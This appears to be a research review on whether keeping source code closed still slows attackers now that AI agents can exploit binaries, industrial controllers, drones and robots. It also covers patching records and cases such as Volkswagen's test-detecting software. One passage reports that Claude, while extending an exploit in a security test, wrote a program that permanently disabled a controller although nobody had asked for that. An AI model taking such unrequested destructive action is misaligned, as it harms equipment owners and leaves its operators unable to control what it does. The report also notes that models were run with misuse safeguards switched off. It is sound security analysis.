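| Agent | Material | Flaws found, out of 20 | False alarms | Approximate cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
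| Codex | Source | 5 | 24 | $28 |
| Claude Code | Source | 7 | 186 | $21 |
| Claude Code with extra instructions | Source | 5 | 77 | $26 |
| Claude Code with extra instructions | Binary | 5 | 10 | $9 |
| Veritas | Binary | 18 | 0 | $390 |

Claude Code with extra instructions found five flaws with the source code and five without it. Only two flaws were found both ways, making eight different flaws in total. Each suspected flaw cost about 30 per cent more to investigate in the binary, a much smaller increase than expected from a λ of 3 to 5.

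This comparison can't settle the value of λ. The version with the source had general advice on reviewing code, while the version with the binary had instructions written for this type of flaw, which may have made up for the missing source. Zheng and colleagues also compiled the programs without the usual optimisations, which rearrange machine code and make it harder to follow. With only 20 flaws, one or two lucky finds would also change the result.

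Veritas's result is firmer evidence that an agent can search a binary thoroughly, but checking every suspected flaw would take about 16 hours of running time per program, compared with about 47 minutes for plain Claude Code on the source. Nobody ran Veritas's method on source code, where the tracing would presumably have been easier.

### From a repair to an exploit

Each time the maker of a closed system repairs a flaw, it still reveals information about that flaw, because anyone who has the old version can compare it with the repaired binary in the update. In *CYBERBINGYM*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents learn from this comparison. They took 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects, with many of the flaws drawn from CyberGym, and gave agents the stripped binaries from before and after each repair, without source code or a description of the flaw. The agents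 had to trigger the flaw in the old version and, separately, take control of a running copy and retrieve a secret from it.

| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Retrieved the secret | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 |

The best rate for triggering flaws on CyberBinGym is close to the best rates on CyberGym, where agents have the source code. The tasks differ, since CyberGym supplies a description of the flaw and CyberBinGym supplies a repaired copy of the program. Still, there is no sign in the results that lacking source code makes it much harder to trigger a flaw that has already been repaired.

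The repaired binary itself helped a great deal. On 20 of the tasks, Codex triggered the flaw 55 per cent of the time with only the old binary and 90 per cent of the time with both. It retrieved the secret in two tasks with only the old binary and in five with both. Part of the gain in triggering flaws comes from the scoring, because an agent got no credit for finding a different flaw that was still unrepaired. But Wijayadi and colleagues also read all 26 successful exploits by the three agents, and in 17 of them the differences between the binaries had led directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. A fix can therefore reveal a flaw even when it isn't published in a public repository, so owners of closed machines also face a greater risk from the day the update appears until they install it.

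Going from a crash to control was much harder. Many failed attempts ended after producing a crash, or continued with an idea that could not have worked. Standard compiler protections made control harder still. When Wijayadi and colleagues switched on these protections and rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, Codex exploited only two, although it still triggered 15 of the flaws.

That drop probably overstates what the protections achieve, because Codex often fails to repeat its successes. In a separate test with three attempts at each of 20 tasks, its chance of repeating a successful exploit works out at under 30 per cent. At that rate, it would have exploited only about six of the 20 programs again even without the protections.

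Each task cost $28 and one in five produced an exploit, so each exploit cost about $140. The researchers had special access to models with misuse safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer might not have got the same help.

### Logic flaws in open drone software

A drone can behave dangerously without its software crashing. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an operator can upload a route and then add a no-fly zone that covers part of it. PX4 accepts the zone but does not reliably check the route again, so the drone may fly into the zone. Another flaw can make the display show "hold" after a pause command while the drone continues to the next waypoint.

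*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. ArduPilot runs on more than a million vehicles, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026). One agent reads the code and proposes a flaw, for instance that the drone will ignore a pause command under certain conditions. A second agent writes a test flight and runs it in a simulator. A third reads the flight log and decides whether the drone did what the first agent predicted. The system treats a fulfilled prediction, rather than a crash, as the sign of a flaw.

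The system proposed 428 possible flaws. It dropped 235 because they involved equipment that the simulator could not properly imitate, such as cameras and winches. It tested the other 193 and reported 147 as real. Two human experts rejected 40 of these and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 previously unknown flaws. More than half concerned commands with invalid or mishandled values, such as a fence with a negative radius.

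In a preliminary trial by Liang and colleagues, four models failed to find a known inconsistency in how PX4 uses the altitude of the drone's home position, even with the complete source files. When the researchers supplied only the relevant pieces of code, GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts. The full system selects such pieces automatically by tracing each command through the source. In a smaller test, this tracing raised the number of proposed flaws from 17 to 28 for PX4, where commands pass between modules indirectly, but only from 22 to 23 for ArduPilot, which mostly uses direct calls.

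Source code may therefore help more with finding logic flaws than memory flaws. In a stripped binary, an agent would have to work out that one number is the home altitude and another is a waypoint's altitude before it could notice that they disagree. The study did not include a closed autopilot, so it can't show how much harder that would be.

These flaws also matter to safety even if no one attacks, and developers can use the system to find them before a pilot does. Some would help an attacker who could send commands to the drone, which is possible where owners leave the radio link unprotected. Konapalli and colleagues point out that the link's standard protocol has no encryption or authentication by default.

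### Closed drones and household robots

People were finding flaws in closed-source drones before AI agents could help. Liang and colleagues cite *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that commercial drones, like open-source ones, are vulnerable to attack.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an agent to test three closed consumer robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window cleaner. They gave the agent only the name of each product, and a human operator guided it and stepped in for safety. The agent and operator found 38 flaws in about seven hours. The researchers could reach 267 mowers of the same make through the flaws in one lawnmower. An attacker near the window cleaner might be able to switch off its suction while it clings to a window.

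Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours without the agent. The estimate is loose because the researchers did not time the work under controlled conditions and several of them work for the company that makes the agent. A separate human team tested the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results.

Keeping the source code secret did little to protect these robots because many of the flaws were missing protections. Some functions required no password, and all the mowers shared the same login details. An attacker can discover this by trying to connect, so having the source code would have helped little. The robots' phone apps, which anyone can download and decompile, revealed more. Secrecy did make repair harder, because outsiders can't fix code they don't have. The exoskeleton's maker also told the researchers that it was not accepting vulnerability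 reports.

### Industrial controllers

Many factories and power plants use programmable logic controllers, computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and heaters. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers to simulated tanks and heating systems. They asked agents to push each process into a harmful state, such as an overheated tank, and keep it there for 30 seconds. The agents could reach the controller over the network, use public software for industrial protocols and see basic readings from the process. They did not know which protocol the controller used, what its stored values meant or how its program worked. They had 100 actions and one hour for each attempt.

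Five models made 240 attempts, and 75 succeeded. In the researchers' setup, the controllers accepted changes from any computer that used the right protocol, so the agents had to discover how to use that access but did not have to find a flaw in the software.

Unfamiliar protocols stopped many of the attempts. In 98 attempts, the agent failed to read any data from the controller, and nearly all of these failures involved the same two controllers. GPT-5.5 read data from those two in 16 of its 24 attempts, while three of the five models never did. An obscure interface can therefore stop one model but barely delay another that is already on sale. Zhou and colleagues regard such barriers as obstacles that will weaken as agents improve.

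Another 62 attempts failed because of the physics of the process or the control program. The agent changed a value that affected the process but could not keep it in the harmful state, often because the controller's logic worked against the change. Agents did better with more detailed readings, succeeding in 57 of 90 attempts, compared with 38 of 90 matching attempts with basic readings. A plant that published its control code but kept its live data private would still withhold something useful to an attacker.

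The success rate is weak evidence of how often an attack on a real plant would work. The agents began with access to the controller's network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. No operator was watching, and the tanks were simulated.

In a September 2026 test, the security company Forescout attacked the controller itself more directly, using Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one industrial controller to another model by the same manufacturer. The controllers ran closed-source software, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. The adapted exploit let the researchers run their own code on the second device. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in Claude fees.

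Forescout's researchers had to contribute a good deal of expertise, including steering the model away from dead ends. They then asked it to extend the exploit, and it wrote a program that permanently disabled the controller. Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours* points out that nobody had asked for that. The test shows that closed software did not stop the researchers and the model from adapting a working attack. It is weak evidence about finding new flaws, because the model started from a flaw that people had already found and exploited.

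### What closure still costs an attacker

When attackers can run a program freely, withholding its source code now seems to increase the computing time they need to find memory flaws more than the skill they need. It helps even less when a device lacks basic protections. It probably still slows attacks on devices with unusual interfaces. It probably also slows searches for logic flaws, because attackers can't read the names and comments that explain what the code is meant to do.

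Keeping source code closed may also help in ways that these experiments did not test. Wijayadi et al., Lee et al. and Zheng et al. all gave their agents a readable binary. An attacker who wants to study a car's brake controller may have to buy the part, open it and extract the software from a locked chip. The studies do not show how long this takes or how often it fails. The attacker can skip this step if the maker posts unencrypted updates on its website.

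Lee and colleagues tested Windows in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could crash and restore as often as they liked. But an attacker who has a controller's binary and no good simulation of the controller has to experiment on a real one, and Forescout's accident shows how that can go wrong. A published simulator, like those for the open autopilots, removes much of this difficulty for both attackers and defenders. Publishing a simulator may have a larger effect than publishing the source code.

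The model fees are small by comparison, but the published costs leave out the researchers' time, the equipment and the months spent building tools such as SLYP and Veritas. Once such a tool exists, other people can use it on new targets without repeating most of that work.

Makers can use the same agents, and they have the source code and hardware and can search before the product goes on sale. Outside inspectors of closed machines can now use agents to search binaries that few people would have had the patience to read. So far, the agents mostly help inspectors find mistakes. None of these experiments asked an agent to find something a maker had hidden on purpose, such as a braking controller that recognises a test track. The controller's software would never crash, so an agent would need another way to tell that its behaviour was wrong.

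## Records of exploitation and patching in deployed software

Experiments can show what an attacker could do with a binary or source code, but measuring how often attackers do it and how quickly makers respond requires records of software in everyday use. Most researchers start from the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers each confirmed vulnerability, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as a severity score. A flaw enters these records only after someone has found and reported it.

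### Seventeen open and closed packages

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open-source packages with nine closed-source ones that did similar jobs, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer and Linux with Windows. Schryen counted the vulnerabilities published for each package between its release and January 2009, then searched vendors' websites and independent databases to see which had a patch.

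Counts of published flaws favour neither open-source nor closed-source software. On average, someone published a new flaw in Firefox 2 every 5 days and in Internet Explorer 7 every 13 days. The average interval was 63 days for OpenOffice but 19 for Microsoft Office, and about 41 days for each of the two web servers. These figures partly measure how hard people looked for flaws. Microsoft's mail program Outlook Express had 23 published flaws in more than seven years, while the open-source Thunderbird had 110 in about four. Outlook Express may have been safer, or hardly anyone may have searched it.

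Flaws in the closed packages were somewhat more severe. On a scale from 0 to 10, typical severity was 6.8 for closed packages and 5.7 for open ones, and the share of highly severe flaws was 46 per cent for closed packages and 30 per cent for open ones. Schryen found that neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If open and closed software did not really differ, gaps at least this large would appear 11 per cent of the time for typical severity and 6 per cent of the time for the share of highly severe flaws.

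The median closed package had no patch for 30.4 per cent of its published flaws, and the median open package for 17.6 per cent. By the same test, this difference is not statistically significant either. Patching varied widely among the closed packages. Microsoft had left 66 per cent of Internet Explorer 7's flaws unpatched but only 4 per cent of Office 2003's. Schryen concludes that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its source is public, although open development seems to prevent the worst patching.

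The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the two kinds of software are alike. With 17 packages, only a large difference could have been statistically significant, and all three comparisons favoured open software. Schryen also recorded whether a patch existed but not how long it took, because the database's dates were unreliable, so the study doesn't show which kind of software has the shorter patch window.

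*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) supports Schryen's conclusion using a different approach. It uses up to a decade of data to examine how soon people found the first few flaws in new versions of popular open- and closed-source programs. Circumstances outside the software affected the timing much more than the software's own properties did.

### Which flaws attackers used

Attackers never use most of the flaws in the catalogue. To find the ones they do use, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of an attack. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, the 2010 study used 400 million alerts collected over two years from 960 clients of one security company. Ransbotham matched the alerts to flaws in the national database and sorted the affected products by hand as open or closed source.

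HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010) reports that attacks on open-source flaws came about three days sooner than attacks on closed-source flaws, and nearly 50 per cent more often. LinuxInsider instead describes the second figure as a 50 per cent higher rate of penetration. For software that updates itself within a week, a three-day difference could determine whether an attack arrives before or after the fix. It matters little for a factory controller that waits months for an update, though 50 per cent more attacks would still matter there.

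Dave Aitel, the critic of Swire's comparison with physical security, thought the analysis could not support its conclusion. *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (Aitel, 2010) argues that a single widely attacked flaw in WordPress, an open-source program for running websites, could skew the whole result. The other main objection is that Microsoft releases its fixes in batches. If Microsoft repairs ten flaws in one monthly update, an attacker needs only one of them to get into machines that lack the update, and so has little reason to write exploits for the other nine. An open-source project that repairs ten flaws on ten different days gives attackers a reason to write ten exploits. Flaws in open-source software would then look more heavily attacked even if attackers broke into the same number of machines.

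Aitel also points out that the data leave out attacks on flaws that defenders did not yet know about, and that alarms from intrusion detection systems may be a skewed sample. One of Ransbotham's results illustrates the second problem. Attacks were more likely and came sooner when there was a detection signature, a pattern the system uses to recognize a particular attack. Ransbotham suggests that attackers study the signatures to learn how the attack works. But a system that relies on signatures can't raise an alarm before it has one, which could explain part of the effect. Aitel did not rerun the analysis, so these objections are reasons to doubt the result but don't show that it is wrong.

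A count by the security firm RiskSense makes the WordPress objection more plausible. Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often* reports that RiskSense examined 2,694 vulnerabilities in 54 major open-source projects and found published exploit code for 89 of them, or 3.3 per cent. In the projects that attackers targeted most, the share was at least 10 per cent. An average for open source depends heavily on which projects a study includes. RiskSense's count covered no closed software, so it can't replace Ransbotham's comparison.

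Records of repair tend to favor open-source software, unlike Ransbotham's records of attack. *Re* (Cran, 2010), a reply to Aitel on the same mailing list, cites a report by Veracode, a company that checks programs for flaws. According to the report, open-source teams fixed their flaws faster than all of Veracode's other users. This is modest evidence about open projects in general, because a volunteer team that signs up for such a service probably cares more about security than most.

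### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Publishing code attracts people who search it for flaws. Their work makes the software safer in the long run only if each flaw they remove leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. If a program has a limited number of flaws, people should find them less often as it ages.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which vulnerabilities are found. The main dataset held 1,391 vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002, and Rescorla dated each flaw from the release of the earliest affected version. Four operating systems, two open and two closed, showed no significant decline. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they first appeared, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. Pooling all the data exaggerates any decline, because a six-year study catches few old flaws. Even with that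 exaggeration, the pooled data imply that half of the flaws would remain undiscovered after about two and a half years.

Rescorla then asked whether someone who finds a flaw should announce it, assuming that the maker releases a fix at the same time. Let C_pub be the damage that attackers do after the announcement, while owners are still installing the fix. Let C_priv be the extra damage that attackers do in secret if they find the flaw first, and p the chance that they would find it. Announcing costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds the flaw again, and otherwise C_priv + C_pub, because the secret eventually gets out. Announcing is therefore better only if

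p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 20. Announcing a flaw is then worthwhile only if p is above 100/120, or 83 per cent. If the stock of flaws hardly shrinks, p is tiny and staying silent is clearly better. Rescorla adds that harm in a few years is preferable to the same harm now, which raises the threshold further.

The result depends on how fast owners install fixes. If automatic updates cut C_pub from 100 to 10, the threshold in the example falls from 83 to 33 per cent. Rescorla also notes that the maker of a closed product may be able to repair a flaw without announcing it, by including the fix in a routine update, while an open project generally can't. This advantage of closed code has shrunk now that AI agents can find a repaired flaw by comparing the old binary with the new one.

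Rescorla described the database as being in bad shape and asked for better data. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, responded with a study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers publish every past version of their code. Ozment could therefore find the day each flaw was introduced and the day it was repaired, which would be impossible with a closed system. In 30 months, people found 39 flaws that had been in version 2.2 from the start. Ozment fitted ten statistical models to the dates. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the number of remaining flaws was falling, with estimates of about 4 and 11 left. Ozment acknowledges that a model without a decline might fit 39 data points just as well.

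Longer studies have strengthened Ozment's side. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, covers seven and a half years of OpenBSD and reports strong statistical evidence of a decline, though it began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. Of the flaws reported over those years, 62 per cent had been there since the beginning. Schryen cites their finding that the median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

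Ozment chose OpenBSD as a favourable case because its developers actively look for flaws. In 12 of Schryen's 17 packages, by contrast, people kept finding flaws at a steady rate, as Rescorla would expect. A falling rate could also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Neither Rescorla nor Ozment could correct for such changes in effort.

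Ozment also measured p more directly. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws, and in 14 cases (7.7 per cent) two or three of them had found the same flaw independently. This rate is too high for the vanishingly small p in Rescorla's main argument, but far below the 83 per cent in the example. It underestimates p over a product's whole life because it covers only the weeks or months between the first report and the patch, and omits attackers, who do not report to Microsoft.

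Ozment suggests that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools and look for the same newly discovered kinds of mistake. This should apply even more to AI agents, since many of them run on the same few models. There is a hint of this in the records of Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some of its published totals in November 2026 after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another. If rival agents also repeat each other's discoveries, p is higher than it was in 2004, and keeping a flaw secret is riskier.

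### The backlog of 2026

AI agents have expanded the search for software vulnerabilities. Clubic's November 2026 article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, but because the total has doubled, they are using about twice as many flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. They may also not have started exploiting the newest ones yet.

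GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, lets researchers report flaws to a project privately. Researchers are using this channel at a record rate, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026).

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to flaws after an AI model finds them. The table shows the state of Anthropic's search of open-source software on 2 November 2026, taken from its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

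| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Models proposed a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. It had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the roughly 31,000 findings that have had no outside review, because the process gives priority to more serious flaws.

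Maintainers had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That share will rise, because many of the reports were recent, but the backlog of unreviewed findings is also growing. In May there were 23,019 findings, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. In early October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave totals of over 29,000 findings and about 6,000 reviews. Within about a month, the models had added almost 9,000 findings, while reviewers had dealt with about 400.

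Some companies are trying to reduce maintainers' workload by filtering the bug reports they receive. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Anthropic instead sends unreviewed findings, as soon as a scan ends, to projects that want them. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends this only for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, and acknowledges that many are overwhelmed.

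Closed vendors are also fixing more flaws. Anthropic noted in a May update on the same project that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Unlike many volunteer projects, these companies can pay staff to handle a surge. But outsiders cannot see how many known flaws a closed vendor has yet to fix, so they cannot tell whether 12 per cent is better or worse than the equivalent figure for closed software.

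Anderson's theorem assumes that the maker fixes each flaw as soon as someone finds it. Open projects came closer to this when they received only a few reports at a time. A project with a hundred unread reports gains little from another hundred people searching its code, but an attacker with the same tools needs only one of the unfixed flaws.

Some of the affected software runs in physical machines. Anthropic's published list includes flaws in open62541, which industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and in wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices. A fix in either project reaches a machine only after the manufacturer builds the new version into its firmware and the owner installs the update.

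### How long machines wait for a patch

Owners of industrial equipment usually install updates during planned shutdowns, because an update that goes wrong can stop production. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured the resulting delay by tracking how many of more than 100,000 industrial devices publicly reachable over the internet moved to a patched version over time after a vulnerability was disclosed.

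One of the study's two published abstracts says that fewer than 30 per cent of the devices had a repaired version within 60 days, and the other says about 50 per cent. Either way, about half or more were still vulnerable after two months, so the 60-day patch window that gave attackers such good odds in the earlier calculation would be optimistic for those devices. It is even more optimistic because the window starts when someone discovers the flaw, while Wang and colleagues started counting only at disclosure.

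The sample may not represent industry as a whole. An owner who leaves a controller open to the internet is probably less careful than most, so other owners may update sooner. But a connected device is easier to update than one that needs a technician's visit. An unpatched controller behind a well-guarded network is also in less danger than one a stranger can contact directly.

In a more recent survey by the security training organisation SANS, 34 per cent of industrial security teams said that they apply vendor-approved patches on a schedule that engineers have set and tested. This figure does not measure the delay before patching, and even a sensible schedule can leave a machine exposed for months.

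Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger (2026), in *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, write that maintenance windows can be months apart or come only during the annual shutdown. A plant may depend on the same vendor's firmware for 15 to 30 years, and much of its equipment may no longer have vendor support. They also write that the time for an exploit to appear fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to less than a day in 2026, but do not explain how the figures were measured. Their employer sells industrial security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The gap between exploit and patch would be serious even if the 2026 figure were far too low, since an exploit that took a month to appear could still arrive most of a year before the next annual shutdown.

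Owners who cannot patch have to protect the machine in other ways. Solsona Zea and colleagues recommend dividing the plant's network into separate zones and strictly controlling remote access. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that the security vendor TXOne suggests virtual patching, which filters out attacks on a known flaw before they reach the device.

Openness affects only some causes of the delay. When a vendor has gone out of business or lost interest, the owner of a closed controller usually has nobody else to ask for a fix. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute told LinuxInsider that a user of open-source software can essentially make the repair alone, whereas a user of closed software is "at the mercy of the company that made it." A plant with open firmware could hire any competent engineer to write the patch, if the hardware accepts firmware from sources other than the manufacturer.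 The engineer would still have to test the patch, and the plant would still have to wait for the next shutdown.

None of these figures covers cars or medical devices, and they can't be assumed to apply there. Openpilot updates reach users over the network, so its patching delays may be closer to a web browser's than a factory's. An insulin pump that can only be updated at a clinic could take longer to patch than either.

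### Flaws that the catalogue does not count

The CVE list also suits ordinary code much better than trained networks. Schryen uses the definition from MITRE, which runs the list, that a vulnerability is a bug attackers can use directly to gain access to a system or network. The dirt-pattern patch that steered openpilot out of its lane did not give anyone such access. The car's software ran as written, and there was no faulty line of code to correct.

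The entries in Anthropic's public list also concern memory errors, failed identity checks, weak encryption and similar mistakes in conventional programs. The industrial devices that Wang and colleagues followed date from before 2018, when few controllers contained a neural network. A neural network that steers a car could therefore have no entries in the vulnerability databases and still follow a painted line into a barrier.

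## Cases in which closed or open code hid, revealed or enabled harm

Vulnerability databases also leave out software that its maker wrote to deceive. Individual cases show how such software stayed hidden, who uncovered it and what access they needed. They can prove that this deception happens but not how often, because they include only the deceptions that somebody exposed and so miss the most successful ones.

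### How Volkswagen's software detected a test

Before a new car goes on sale, regulators measure its emissions in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while its speed follows a fixed schedule, which is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used this schedule to detect when a test might be under way, and kept the emission controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

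*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reconstructs how the software recognised an emissions test. When the engine started, the software checked that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were consistent with a test. It then compared the distance the car had covered at each moment with upper and lower limits stored for each test. The American city test, for example, covers 17.8 kilometres in 1,877 seconds. Driving on a fast motorway or sitting in a traffic jam takes a car outside such limits. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every stored test, the software switched to its dirtier mode.

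Software for the Passat from December 2014 also checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, which isn't necessary when a car is tested on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by then.

This kind of cheating still works if the software sometimes mistakes a shopping trip for a test, because the car just runs cleanly for a while. In the early 1990s, General Motors used a much cruder clue, which was whether the air conditioning was on. Laboratories tested cars with it off, so the company's Cadillacs burned a dirtier mixture whenever it was on. General Motors had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars.

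Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing its cars on the road, without reading their code. In 2013, a team at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The team needed only the cars and access to their exhaust pipes. The measurements, published in 2014, showed that the cars behaved differently on the road but did not explain why.

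The explanation came from material that Volkswagen and Bosch, which built the engine computer and wrote its software, had not meant the public to study. Contag and colleagues got copies of the software from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines for speed. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's technical documents. One has 8,771 pages, and the diagram of the test detector is on page 3,102 under the name "acoustic condition". The researchers couldn't be certain the documents were genuine, but they checked key parts against the software. They found strong evidence that Bosch had created the detector and that Volkswagen had enabled it for its cars.

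They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for the same trick in other binaries. It searches for code that compares a value with an upper and a lower curve, and checks whether a known emissions test fits between the two. CurveDiff analysed 924 versions of the engine software, taking less than two minutes each on average, and found code that probably detects an emissions test in 406. In 333 of these, at least one stored test was active.

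A cheating controller never crashes, which is a problem for AI agents used as inspectors. CurveDiff partly addresses this problem, because the inspectors knew from the published test schedule what to look for. But the method finds only cheats of similar design, and would miss the timer-based one that Contag and colleagues found by hand in the Fiat 500X. The researchers analysed whatever Volkswagen software they could get, including many versions for the same models, so the 406 detections don't mean that 44 per cent of cars cheated.

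Public source code would have made the detector easier to find, but someone would still have had to look for it. Repair shops could download the binaries for years, and the name "acoustic condition" made the detector seem related to engine noise. Publishing the code might have done more to deter Volkswagen than to help readers, because any competitor could later have found the detector and reported it.

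The published test schedule made the cheating possible. A road test on an unpredictable route is harder to cheat, for the same reason that Swire's randomly moved traps are harder to avoid. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's announcement that testing on rollers is "just not enough anymore".

### Two reviews of Toyota's source code

Even reviewers with the source code can disagree about what it does. After drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers to examine the electronic throttle. Toyota gave them confidential access to more than 280,000 lines of code. In 2011, NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous incidents, but that the lack of proof did not rule out such a fault.

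In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a different account in a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed, injuring the driver and killing a passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert working for the plaintiffs, had studied the code with a team for well over a year in a guarded room. He testified that a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop a task that both controlled the throttle and ran several of the checks on it, which could leave the throttle open. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

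The two reviews had different purposes and different amounts of time. NASA was looking for a fault that could explain many reports, while Barr had to convince a jury that the software had probably caused one crash. They also had different information. According to Barr, Toyota had told NASA that the memory corrected such errors automatically, but in the 2005 Camry it did not. If he is right, NASA's engineers could have underestimated the danger even if they understood every line of code.

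Barr's full report remained confidential, so other engineers could not check its reasoning against the code. Publishing the code and the hardware specification would have let them examine the disputed task and settle the question about the memory. They still could not have determined what happened in that Camry, because a corrupted bit leaves no trace once the computer restarts.

### Secret ciphers in police radios

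TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. Some networks carry commands as well as speech, so a power company can use TETRA to operate circuit breakers in a distant substation. The European standards institute ETSI introduced TETRA in 1995 with a public protocol but secret ciphers. Manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the ciphers.

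The Dutch security company Midnight Blue began studying TETRA in 2021. The slides for its *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) describe how its researchers used several previously unknown flaws in a Motorola radio to extract the ciphers. One cipher, TEA1, had a deliberate weakness. A step in the calculation reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which cuts the number of possible keys from about 1.2 × 10²⁴ to about 4.3 billion. Ordinary computers can try that many in minutes, and Midnight Blue demonstrated the attack on a laptop from 1998. Many industrial users had TEA1 because ETSI reserved the stronger ciphers for emergency services and similar bodies.

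Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended it in an interview with the journalist Kim Zetter (*Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). He said export rules had required the weakness, and he declined to call it a backdoor. Manufacturers knew about it, but buyers generally did not. Governments had strongly recommended keeping the ciphers secret. He agreed that ETSI could publish them anyway but had no answer when Zetter asked why it didn't.

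Murgatroyd also argued that, apart from the weakness in TEA1, the flaws Midnight Blue found were in the public protocol. This is partly right. One flaw arises because radios accept a time signal that an attacker can forge, and another because messages include nothing to show whether they have been altered. But Midnight Blue traces a third to the authentication algorithm, which was also secret. The protocol flaws are also a warning to advocates of openness, because nobody had reported them in more than 20 years. Midnight Blue blames the secrecy of the ciphers for the lack of public research on the whole system.

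Midnight Blue contacted the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited until July 2023 to tell the public. Dutch guidelines suggest six months for flaws in hardware, but the researchers needed longer to reach the affected organisations. The researchers know of no firm evidence that anyone has used the flaws. That is weak reassurance, because an eavesdropper can carry out the attack on TEA1 just by listening, which leaves nothing to detect.

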